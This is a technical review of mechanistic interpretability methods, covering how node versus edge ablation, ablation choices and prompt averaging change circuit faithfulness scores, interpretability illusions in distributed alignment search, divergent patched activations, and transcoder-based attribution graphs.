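In both rows, the claimed circuit omits the edge from A to D, which affects the answer. The edge test gives a low score when that edge helps the model and a score above 100% when it works against the answer. The node test gives 100% in both cases.

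Makou and colleagues call these two kinds of test *source-level* and *edge-level* evaluation. Source-level evaluation keeps all the outgoing edges of any node with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit.

### Testing the IOI circuit by its edges

Wang and colleagues traced the connections in the IOI circuit by changing what one head sends to particular later heads, so their circuit specifies which heads read from which. But they measured its 87% faithfulness by ablating the heads outside the circuit, which left all the connections between the remaining heads in place. For example, the circuit includes no direct connections from the previous-token heads to the name movers, but those connections stayed active during the test.

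Miller and colleagues repeated the test by ablating every edge outside the circuit, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues had proposed. The median score rose to well over 100%, which is not an improvement because it means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than GPT-2 does. The edges outside the circuit must therefore, on balance, reduce the logit difference.

Whether a score above 100% counts against a circuit depends on what the circuit is for. Researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has a separate measure for each. Both measures use a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. One is the area under the curve, which rewards a method for finding whatever helps the model do the task. The other is the area between the curve and 100%, which penalises scores above 100%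 as much as scores below it. An explanation of how GPT-2 performs the task needs the second measure, because the components that suppress the correct answer are part of what GPT-2 does.

### Six choices behind one percentage

The choice between nodes and edges is one of six that Miller and colleagues identify in any ablation test of a circuit.

| Choice | Options | Choice behind the 87% |
|---|---|---|
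| Size of the units | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean, or the activation from another prompt | Mean over prompts with three unrelated names |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those outside the circuit | Only those outside the circuit |
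| Direction | Damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one | Damage a clean run |
| Which set | The circuit or everything else | Everything else |

They compared seven published studies and found that no two made the same six choices. Testing whole paths is the most precise option, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they left it out of their experiments.

Depending on the last two choices, a researcher can ablate everything outside the circuit in a clean run, or restore the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run. Both test whether the circuit alone gives the model's answer, but they are not equivalent, because in the corrupted run clean information can leave the restored nodes along edges that are not in the circuit.

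On the IOI circuit, several other choices also changed the score. Replacing activations with those from a single other prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with a mean, but the difference was statistically significant only for node ablation. Ablating every token position also lowered the score, and computing the mean over more prompts raised it.

A circuit for Python documentation was just as sensitive to how it was tested. Heimersheim and Janiak found it in a four-layer model, where it predicts the next argument name in a function's description. They specified its edges and token positions but tested only its nodes, at all positions. When Miller and colleagues restricted the circuit to the specified positions, its scores fell sharply, which suggests that a significant part of the computation happens at other positions. With edge ablation, the circuit scored much better with mean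 values than with activations from another prompt. Heimersheim and Janiak could therefore have become more or less confident in the circuit, depending on the test they chose.

Newer models also show this kind of sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds circuits by replacing activations with those from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, circuits for the same documentation task scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that survived a change of ablation generally kept most of the model's edges, which makes sense because the replacement values matter more when the test replaces more of the network.

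### Variation between prompts

The 87% is also an average over prompts, and Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matches the model poorly on many of them. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and on a few prompts the score was tens of thousands of percent. Scores were also consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

The extreme values probably arise because the score is a ratio. If the full model barely prefers the right name, with a logit difference of 0.01, and the circuit gives 2, the score for that prompt is 20,000%. The order in which a researcher averages and divides therefore matters. The published ratio, $F(C)/F(M)$, averages the logit differences first and then divides. Miller and colleagues also computed the ratio for each prompt and then averaged:

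$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{circuit's logit difference}}{\text{model's logit difference}}\right].$$

This gave substantially higher percentages. To see how the two orders of averaging can differ, suppose the model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit scores 3 and 2. Averaging the scores first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%.

Neither number describes this circuit well. Averaging first lets errors in opposite directions cancel, and averaging the ratios gives too much weight to prompts on which the model is nearly indifferent. The average absolute gap, which is 1 in this example, avoids both problems. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting worst-case performance as well as the average, and argue that a good circuit's faithfulness should vary little across prompts. Otherwise, a circuit search may have selected a circuit whose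 very high scores on some prompts offset very low scores on others.

### When the ablation decides which circuit is correct

Miller and colleagues show that the correct circuit can depend on the test. They use a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known algorithm, compiled by a program called Tracr. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

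Only four nodes matter: the input, one MLP block, one attention head and the output. The edge directly from the input to the attention head carries a lot of information, but the head uses only each token's position, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing this edge's activation with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing the head uses, so the edge can be left out of the circuit. Replacing it with zeros destroys the position information, so the edge has to stay in. Both answers are correct because the two ablations define different tasks, and working out the positions is part of the task only under zero ablation.

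Conmy and colleagues had used this model to compare three search algorithms. They defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, but the algorithms searched by replacing activations with those from other prompts, and none fully recovered the circuit. Two of the algorithms scored nodes instead of edges. To turn those scores into a circuit, Conmy and colleagues kept every edge between two important nodes, which wrongly includes edges that don't matter themselves. Miller and colleagues converted the two algorithms to score edges and redefined the correct circuit to match the ablation used in the search. All three algorithms then recovered it perfectly.

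The choice of corrupted prompt has a similar effect. Mueller and colleagues note that if the corrupted IOI prompt swaps one name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than simply producing the right name. The effect can be large, as it was for a circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays. Accuracy was measured as how often the right sport, out of three, got the highest logit. Mean-ablating the whole model reduced accuracy to chance, about 33%. Using activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduced it to 0%, because those activations favored a wrong answer. The isolated circuit also scored about 0% under this ablation. Miller and colleagues note that this does not refute the original researchers, who wanted only to find where in the model the recall happens.

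### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Whether we test nodes or edges also affects comparisons between circuits. Finding different edges for two kinds of input does not necessarily mean that the model processes them differently. Makou and colleagues checked this on a task that requires the same computation for every input. The model sees five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again, and has to produce the target. The words in each prompt are unrelated and come from one of four bands, based on how often they appear in the training data. A fifth condition samples words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

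The study ran an edge-by-edge search three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits. The four larger models were at least 92.9% accurate on the task in every band. The smallest was much less accurate, so its results are harder to interpret.

The circuits looked specialised by band. In all five models, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were consistently bigger. The share of edges that appeared in all five conditions fell from 65.5% in the smallest model to 15.4% in the largest, as if larger models had developed more circuitry for particular bands.

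However, the circuits worked on one another's inputs. On average, a circuit was only 2 or 3 percentage points more accurate on its own band than on the others. Makou and colleagues also took the model's internal state at the last token of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. Makou and colleagues call the mismatch *phantom specialization*.

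In the largest model, circuits for rarer words transferred better to common words (92.1% accuracy) than circuits for common words did to rarer ones (71.7%). This is probably because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the asymmetry ran the other way in four of the five models.

### The shared core

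If the model uses one mechanism, the edges that all the circuits share should contain it. Makou and colleagues first kept only the edges found in all five conditions. This strict core had 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. They also tried keeping edges found in at least three of the five conditions, which recovered at least 99% of the accuracy the strict core had lost in the four larger models. A model with several interchangeable routes would produce this pattern, because different searches would keep different routes and the strict core would contain only fragments of each.

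The heads in the strict core also fit what researchers already knew about copying. Previous-token heads and induction heads were both more common there than elsewhere. In this task, induction heads find what followed an earlier occurrence of the same text. In one model, every induction head was in the strict core.

By contrast, of the edges found in just one band, only 1% or 2% turned up in all three searches on that band. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges in the whole circuits appeared in all three searches on the same band, yet the circuits performed about equally well on one another's test data. Enumerating every circuit in toy networks has also revealed many that work equally well.

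Another experiment added edges from one band's circuit to the strict core. In the largest model this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 on the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as those found in only one band. But the gain equals the gap between the strict core and the full circuits, which suggests they added every edge in that band's circuit outside the core. The result is still good evidence against specialisation, but it is weaker evidence about the edges unique to one band.

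### How much source-level testing can hide

When Makou and colleagues tested the strict core at source level, it appeared nearly complete. In the largest model, its accuracy was about 97% at source level but about 12% at edge level, a difference of 85 percentage points. The difference was smallest in the smallest model, at 22 points.

These figures describe the strict core, a deliberately incomplete circuit. The full circuits in the largest model already averaged 88% accuracy at edge level, so source-level testing could have added at most 12 points. The 85-point figure is therefore not a typical error in published scores, but it does show that a source-level test can fail to distinguish a badly incomplete circuit from a working one. Here, the core scored higher at source level than the full circuits did at edge level.

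Makou and colleagues' recommendation to treat source-level results as an upper bound fits their copying task, where the extra edges help, but it doesn't hold in general. On the IOI circuit, the node test gave 87% and the edge test gave well over 100%, because the extra edges reduced the logit difference. A researcher can't know which way the node test is wrong without running the edge test.

### Would the method notice two mechanisms?

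Circuits from different bands might also transfer well because the tests aren't sensitive enough to detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore built a positive control, a case known to contain two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. One cue requires the model to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, while the other requires it to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised during training.

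Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, Makou and colleagues checked that the rules used different parts of the network. In six models, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised table, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse.

They then ran the same search and comparisons on these six models. The edge overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number found in either. This overlap was 0.79 for circuits from the same rule and 0.21 for circuits from different rules, where circuit size alone would give 0.14. The extra edges from one rule's circuit gave no benefit on the other rule. In the frequency experiments, the extra edges from one band helped on other bands at least 81% as much as on their own band.

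This control shows that the method does not always report successful transfer. But it is an easy case because one mechanism relies on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. Two mechanisms that share most of their components would be harder to tell apart. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the control does not show whether the method would detect competing mechanisms in an ordinary language model.

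The frequency experiments could also have missed small effects. The smallest own-band advantage they had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They did detect an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. Makou and colleagues attribute it to the use of activations from other prompts, since it disappeared under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation. This is weak evidence, because zero ablation reduced the larger models to near chance. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point on any band with zero ablation, leaving almost no room for an advantage.

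The search kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so if two bands use the same edge at different positions, their circuits will appear to transfer better than they should. Because the nodes were whole heads and MLP blocks, the study could not detect different features within the same component. The subject–verb task supported the main result, since extra edges were at least 94% as useful on other bands, but Makou and colleagues did not repeat the source-level comparison for this task.

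### When a node test is enough

The practical case for working with nodes is strongest when searching for a circuit, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* that this forces edge searches to treat whole heads and MLP blocks as single units. Their node search goes down to individual neurons. On the IOI task in GPT-2, it removed half of the MLP blocks and well over half of the MLP neurons while keeping 95.8% accuracy. It also used between a third and an eleventh of the memory that earlier methods needed. A node search can therefore examine smaller components than an edge search, although it does not identify the connections between them.

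Node searches sometimes find better circuits than edge searches. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the *MIB* benchmark, which counts each node as all of its outgoing edges so that node circuits get no advantage in size. On the measure that rewards task performance, a gradient-based edge method scored 1.20 on IOI in GPT-2, while its node equivalent scored 0.28. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the node method scored higher, 1.69 to 1.00.

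Saving compute is a weaker reason to test nodes instead of edges when the circuit is already finished. An edge test needs one ablated run per prompt, as a node test does, but it uses more memory because each node receives its own mixture of clean and corrupted inputs. Miller and colleagues released software that runs edge tests efficiently.

A node test is appropriate if the claim is only about nodes, such as that a certain group of heads can perform a task when everything else is ablated. Such a claim can be useful, but it doesn't establish which connections between the nodes matter. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that circuits for different tasks shared many more nodes than edges, because the model used the same components but connected them in partly different ways. Hanna and colleagues found one circuit that contained at least 90%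 of the nodes in the published IOI circuit but had a faithfulness of 0%. In a subject–verb task, a search that missed a single essential edge, from the input to the first MLP block, produced completely unfaithful circuits.

Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level of detail at which it was specified. If a researcher specifies edges, the test should ablate edges, and if the circuit applies only at certain token positions, the test should distinguish those positions from the rest. There is often no single right replacement value, because the choice depends on which steps the researcher wants to count as part of the task.

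## Can patching one direction inside a component mislead?

Node tests and edge tests usually replace a component's whole output, which can carry several pieces of information. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, for example, pass on both which name is repeated and whether it came first or second. To study one of these separately, researchers patch the output along a single direction, assuming that each concept corresponds to a direction (the linear representation hypothesis).

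This direction may not line up with any one neuron, so checking neurons one by one may miss it. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search (DAS, 2023) uses gradient descent to look for a direction $v$ such that patching along $v$ makes the model answer as if the concept had changed. Like the pruning objective, DAS rewards any direction that produces the right output, regardless of how it does so. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS can succeed even inside a component that contributes almost nothing to the task.

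### How two inert directions make an effective one

A patch along $v$ can change the answer only if the activation along $v$ differs between the two prompts and later components respond to changes along $v$. A direction that the model uses to represent the concept has both properties, but so can the sum of two unrelated directions that each have only one. The activation along a *disconnected* direction varies with the concept but doesn't affect later components. The activation along a *dormant* direction can affect the output but is the same on all ordinary prompts. Patching along either direction alone does nothing, but patching along their sum can change the answer.

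Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and computes $y = 0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. Unit $h_1$ is disconnected, $h_2$ is dormant, and $h_3$ carries the signal. The table shows what happens when we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5.

| Part patched | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
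| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along the diagonal direction in the last row sets the sum $h_1 + h_2$ to 5, its value in the other run, and leaves the difference $h_1 - h_2$ at 1, so $h_1$ becomes 3 and $h_2$ becomes 2. Unit $h_2$ is zero on every ordinary input, but now it adds 4 to the output. The result is the same as if we had patched $h_3$, even though this patch does not change $h_3$.

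### An idle MLP block in the IOI circuit

An MLP block has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each block computes the activations of 3,072 hidden neurons and multiplies them by a matrix $W_\text{out}$ to write 768 numbers to the residual stream. The hidden directions that have no effect on what the block writes therefore form a space of at least 2,304 dimensions, called the *null space* of $W_\text{out}$.

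Makelov and colleagues studied the MLP block in layer 8, which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this block contributes little to the IOI task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search the block's hidden neurons at the last token for a direction encoding which name came first. For comparison, they also searched the residual stream after layer 8 for such a direction. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, with names and sentence templates that they had not used when searching.

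The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed and how often it flipped the prediction. A removal above 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

| Part patched | Logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, null-space part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
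| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, part ignored by the name movers removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model choose the right name, but patching one direction within it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Removing the direction's null-space part eliminated most of that effect, even though patching that part alone has no effect. The MLP's output to the residual stream normally hardly varied with name order along the direction that the name mover heads read, but it varied strongly after the patch.

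Using more dimensions did not solve the problem. Patching a learned 100-dimensional subspace of the same block removed 62% of the logit difference. This fell to 17% when Makelov and colleagues patched the null-space and remaining parts as separate directions, so that variation in one could no longer activate the other.

Makelov and colleagues also ran the search on an MLP block with random weights and added the change caused by the patch to the real block's output. The effect was even stronger than with the original direction. The direction's existence therefore depends less on what the block has learned than on the block's position in the model. When one component passes a signal to a later one through the residual stream, any MLP block between them can read that signal, and the block's $W_\text{out}$ can usually write in the direction that the later component reads. For this reason they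 expect such illusions to be common, though they demonstrated them in only two tasks.

### A direction that the model does use

The learned direction in the residual stream did much better. Every direction in the stream can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that cannot directly affect where the three name movers attend. The patch still worked almost as well.

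They also calculated which direction in the stream most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. Among the heads they checked, only the S-inhibition heads wrote to the learned direction differently depending on name order, which agrees with the earlier account of the circuit.

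They recommend searching in the residual stream because it carries everything that earlier components have written at that token position. Information about the concept from an earlier component therefore cannot bypass the patch at that position, whereas information from the S-inhibition heads can bypass an MLP block.

### Patching a fact and editing a fact

The second task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and for each pair trained a direction to make the model give one landmark the other's location. The patch often succeeded in many layers, but it stopped working when they removed the direction's null-space part. Patching the whole MLP activation also had a negligible effect.

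This bears on a method called ROME, which edits facts by changing an MLP block's weights. It adds a *rank-one* matrix, the product of a column vector $a$ and a row vector $b^\top$, to $W_\text{out}$. Hase and colleagues had found in 2023 that such edits work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues explain this by showing that every one-direction patch has a matching rank-one edit. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the block's hidden activations on the two prompts, the edit that reproduces a patch from B into A is

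$$W_\text{out}' = W_\text{out} + ab^\top, \qquad a = \big((u_B - u_A)^\top v\big)\, W_\text{out} v, \qquad b^\top u_A = 1.$$

In the copying network, we can treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ as the MLP neurons and $h_3$ as the signal passing around the block. The block's output weights are then (0, 2). For the patch from 5 into 1, $a$ is 4 and we can take $b = (1, 0)$, so the edited weights are (4, 2). On input 1, the edited block writes 4, and the network outputs 5. The edit works even though the original block always wrote 0.

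In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues also closely matched ROME's edits with interventions along a single direction. When they removed the null-space part of that direction, the interventions had almost no effect. It is fine for an edit to activate a dormant pathway, because an edit is supposed to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the layer originally stored the fact.

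### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several of the researchers behind DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reproduced the main IOI measurements but rejected the word "illusion". They regard the effect of the diagonal patch as a fact about how the network's representations are arranged, which a good method should be able to discover.

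Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the null-space part can make a good direction fail the test, since earlier layers may write information that later layers do not read. Their example is $h_3$ in the copying network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which cannot affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along only the second part changes the output from 1 to 1.8, while the full patch changes it to 5.

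The general point is sound, but the example depends on using a vector of length 0.45 in a formula for vectors of length 1. After rescaling the vector to length 1, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes the test. The diagonal direction also passes, because the output depends on the three units only through the direction (0, 2, 1), and removing the null-space part of either direction leaves only (0, 2, 1), up to scale. The test distinguishes $h_3$ from the diagonal only if we treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ as one component and $h_3$ as another. Removing the null-space part of the diagonal then leaves only $h_2$, and patching along $h_2$ has no effect.

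Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on component boundaries. If we rotate the axes of the hidden layer, the diagonal can become the unit that carries the signal, with one of the other two units disconnected and the other dormant. They reply that the same rotation in a real transformer would mix the activations of attention heads and MLP blocks, which seem to have different functions.

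Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence weak, interpreting a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure because their own studies often reach much higher rates, such as about 85% on a reasoning task in the Alpaca model. A percentage of the logit difference can also exaggerate a tiny change. If only two names are possible and a patch lowers the probability of the right one from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. But GPT-2's average logit difference on these prompts was about 3.3, so removing 46.7% of it is a substantial effect. Several heads share the name-order signal, so a component can matter without flipping the prediction.

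Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, whereas the IOI experiment used new examples for testing. A direction that always makes the model output "Rome" would pass the factual-recall test, but it probably would not work for any other fact. The experiment still shows that a patch can succeed without locating a fact, but it provides little evidence about what DAS finds when researchers train it on many examples and test it on new ones.

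The two groups still disagree about how to explain a component that has no effect as a whole but contains a direction with a large effect. Wu and colleagues note that the copying network can be described as computing $x - x + x$. Its output is

$$(h_1 + h_2) - (h_1 - h_2) + h_3,$$

and the first two terms always cancel on ordinary inputs. On this view, the diagonal patch changes one of two real signals. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible and that they have no definition of the "true" explanation. But they doubt that strong signals cancel so precisely in every MLP block that happens to lie between two communicating components. The random-weight experiment supports them, because training cannot have taught random weights to carry two cancelling signals about name order. The disagreement does not divide neatly by author. Atticus Geiger signed the reply and is also an author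 of the version that Makelov and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2024.

### Comparing a direction with the whole component

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when a learned direction will have a larger effect than the whole activation. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the activation between two prompts, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. For small changes, the effects are approximately

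$$\text{whole activation: } w^\top \Delta, \qquad \text{unit direction } d\text{: } (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta).$$

If we divide the activation into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to that of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. For a single pair of prompts, the largest effect that any direction can have is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w^\top \Delta + \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert\big).$$

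For $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the copying network, $\Delta = (4, 0)$ and $w = (0, 2)$. Patching both units has an effect of 0, but patching only the diagonal direction has an effect of ½(0 + 2 × 4) = 4, the same as the change from 1 to 5. A search for the direction with the largest effect will therefore choose the diagonal.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree when the component does matter. If $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does patching only along $\Delta$. Patching along the direction with the largest effect gives 1.207, because it leaves out the perpendicular direction, whose effect is −0.207. The larger effect does not mean that this direction represents the concept more cleanly.

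Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the last internal state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. For movie reviews in a small Qwen model, patching a DAS direction changed the log odds of the answer about three times as much as patching the whole state did. Training DAS to match the effect of changing the input, instead of rewarding larger effects, removed most of this excess across fourteen models. In earlier layers, ordinary DAS also had a larger effect than the whole-state patch at most locations, including some where the whole-state patch had no significant effect.

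Even Makelov and colleagues' successful direction scored higher when patched than the whole residual stream did, 140.7% against 123.6%. The other checks still support the claim that the model uses this direction, but the extra 17 points don't add to that evidence. Flip rates can hide such an excess because they count each prediction as flipped at most once.

Patching the whole component is a useful reference because it involves no training. But a result near zero does not prove that the component is idle, since real signals inside it may cancel out or its effect may depend on the state of other components. Patching the whole state at only some token positions can also overshoot the effect of replacing the whole input. In one Pythia model, patching the adjective and verb of a review produced about 120% of that effect.

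### Do patched activations look natural?

In the copying network, the patched activation (3, 2, 1) is suspicious because $h_2$ is never 2 on an ordinary input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) investigates how often interventions produce activations that the model would not produce by itself, and when this matters.

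Unnatural combinations are hard to avoid. Suppose that a concept's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside. Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates can produce points outside the natural region for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates, in which any combination of values is allowed. They also examined three common kinds of intervention in language models, including a version of DAS. In each case, the patched activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

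This does not by itself invalidate a result. If the unnatural part lies in a direction that all later computation ignores, it cannot affect a claim about the output. The danger is that it activates a *hidden pathway*, one that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example in which a network answers "class A" if the sum of three units is positive:

$$\max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \quad \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5), \quad \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

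The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the first B activation to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A. But the only active unit is the third, which is zero on all four natural activations, so the patch produces the expected answer through a mechanism that no natural example uses.

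Grant and colleagues suggest checking which units become active, and moving the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations to see whether the effect survives. Here the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the score falls to 0. However, a mixture of natural activations is not necessarily natural itself, and the second check can also reject too much. The other patched B activation, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), activates only the first unit, which natural class A inputs use, but moving it to the nearest mixture also lowers its score to 0.

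A patch may have side effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same patch gives class A as intended when a separate context signal is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, the patched network chooses a third class, which the unpatched network never chooses at those values. Testing a patch on one narrow set of prompts could miss this.

Researchers can also try to keep activations natural when choosing what to patch. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible, rather than those with the largest effect. If the subspaces are nearly independent, swapping the contents of one should rarely create an unusual combination. The method also patches the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend.

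Grant and colleagues instead add a penalty to DAS when a patched activation is far from the average natural activation with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the patched activations more natural without reducing the accuracy of the interventions. In small artificial tasks, training on a version of the penalty alone found directions that worked better on classes left out of training. But the penalty does not distinguish harmless departures from natural activations from harmful ones, and Grant and colleagues warn that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the departure is smaller.

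## What do circuits built from learned features leave out?

Attention heads and neurons often mix several functions, so many researchers now train a second network to extract simpler features and use those features as nodes. These nodes are usually easier to interpret, but the second network only approximates the model, and a circuit built from its features is still a partial analysis.

### Autoencoders and transcoders

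A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, $b$ is a constant vector and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error. Training rewards a small error and few active features. For example, if $x = (3, 2.2)$ and $b = 0$, and the active features contribute $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, then the error is $(0, 0.2)$. Researchers usually label a feature the same way they label a neuron, based on the texts that activate it most.

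An autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how an MLP block computed it. A *transcoder* reads the block's input and predicts its output through sparse features, so it can stand in for the block. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, use a cross-layer version. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $a^k$ holds the activations of the features at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

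$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}.$$

Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token on average, and an error of about 21.7%.

### From features to an attribution graph

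Replacing every MLP block with these predictions gives a *replacement model*, whose errors build up from layer to layer. To correct these errors for a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on it and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values from that run. They then add each layer's reconstruction error back as a constant. The resulting *local* replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

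An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features at each token position, the input tokens, the errors and the likely output tokens. With attention and normalisation fixed, one feature affects the input of another linearly, so the edge from source $s$ to target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route between the two that passes through no other feature. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. If it receives 1.6 from an earlier feature, 0.9 from an error and −0.5 from an input token, its input is 2.0.

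Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output along all paths, ignoring the signs of the edges. They keep the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, which removes roughly 90% of the nodes.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) give an example using *circuit-tracer*, a free software library for building these graphs. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised features for California to ten times their original value. The most likely answer changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%. This is good evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to find the capital.

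### Errors with no explanation

The local replacement model matches the original because the error terms make up the difference, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops there. Someone who follows only the features may mistake a late feature for the start of a computation that began inside an error node.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

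Two scores measure the problem. *Completeness* is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than errors. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens through features alone. If a path has three steps and errors supply 10% of the input at each, completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

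On one example prompt, the 18-layer model's graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 using ordinary transcoders, which write to only one layer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. High scores mean that errors supply little of the graph's influence, but they do not show that the features follow the model's own steps. The scores also do not measure any computation the graph misses because its attention patterns are fixed.

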